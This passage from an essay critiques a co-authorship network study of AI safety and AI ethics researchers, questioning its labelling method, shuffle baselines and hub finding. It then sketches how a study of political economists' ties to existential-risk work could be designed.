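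Adding a third label, "mixed", changes the result for the six researchers. Suppose the paper by Cat and Dev uses both vocabularies, so both of them count as mixed. Ann and Bob are still pure safety, and Eve and Flo are still pure ethics. Now only two of the six links, Ann with Bob and Eve with Flo, join two specialists in the same field. That is 33 percent, compared with 83 percent when the same people and papers are sorted using two labels.

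The method also produces some homophily by itself, because co-authors' labels come partly from the papers they wrote together. Two people who have written only with each other always get the same label. To rule out chance, Roytburg and Miller repeatedly shuffled the labels among the authors at random and found that real homophily was significantly higher. But shuffling also separates the labels from the papers that produced them, so real co-authors would look more alike than shuffled ones even if nobody preferred to work with their own side. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only papers they had not written together.

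The other headline finding, according to the study's abstract, is that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of the links between the fields, but the study's results rank authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Almost any two groups of these authors, even meaningless ones, would be connected mainly through the same few people. Academic networks often have such hubs, so the finding is very weak evidence of a rift between safety and ethics.

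A less publicised result is more persuasive. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The labelling problem affects this figure too, but probably less, because most of these pairs never wrote together. The gap suggests a real but moderate separation, with about a fifth fewer connections than expected by chance.

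The true separation could also be wider than the study found. Much safety research appears on web forums or comes from companies and non-profits that do not submit it to conferences, and the people who write it may be the least likely to know anyone in AI ethics. But researchers can read and use each other's work without writing together, and a map of co-authors would not show this.

No comparable study covers political economists. Adding them to this one would not work, because they publish mostly in journals and books, which conference records leave out. Many also write alone, so a map of co-authors would show them as isolated even if they talked to computer scientists every week. Citations, acknowledgements, shared grants and conference speaker lists would be better evidence of contact.

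Sorting papers by keyword would also be misleading. Jascha Bareis and two colleagues dismissed fears of runaway AI in a review full of AI safety vocabulary, so a program that counted terms might group it with the research they attack. Labels would have to be based on people's training or department. Someone would also have to read a sample of the citations, because a political economist who cites Nick Bostrom to mock him has hardly joined Bostrom's field.

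Such a study would also need a baseline. Political economists may seldom work with computer scientists on any topic, so their absence from work on existential risk might not be specific to that subject. The study could compare it with topics that have long been relevant to both disciplines, such as online platforms or automation. If the two disciplines collaborated on those topics but not on existential risk, it would seem more likely that the critics chose to set the claim aside than that they did so because of where they publish.
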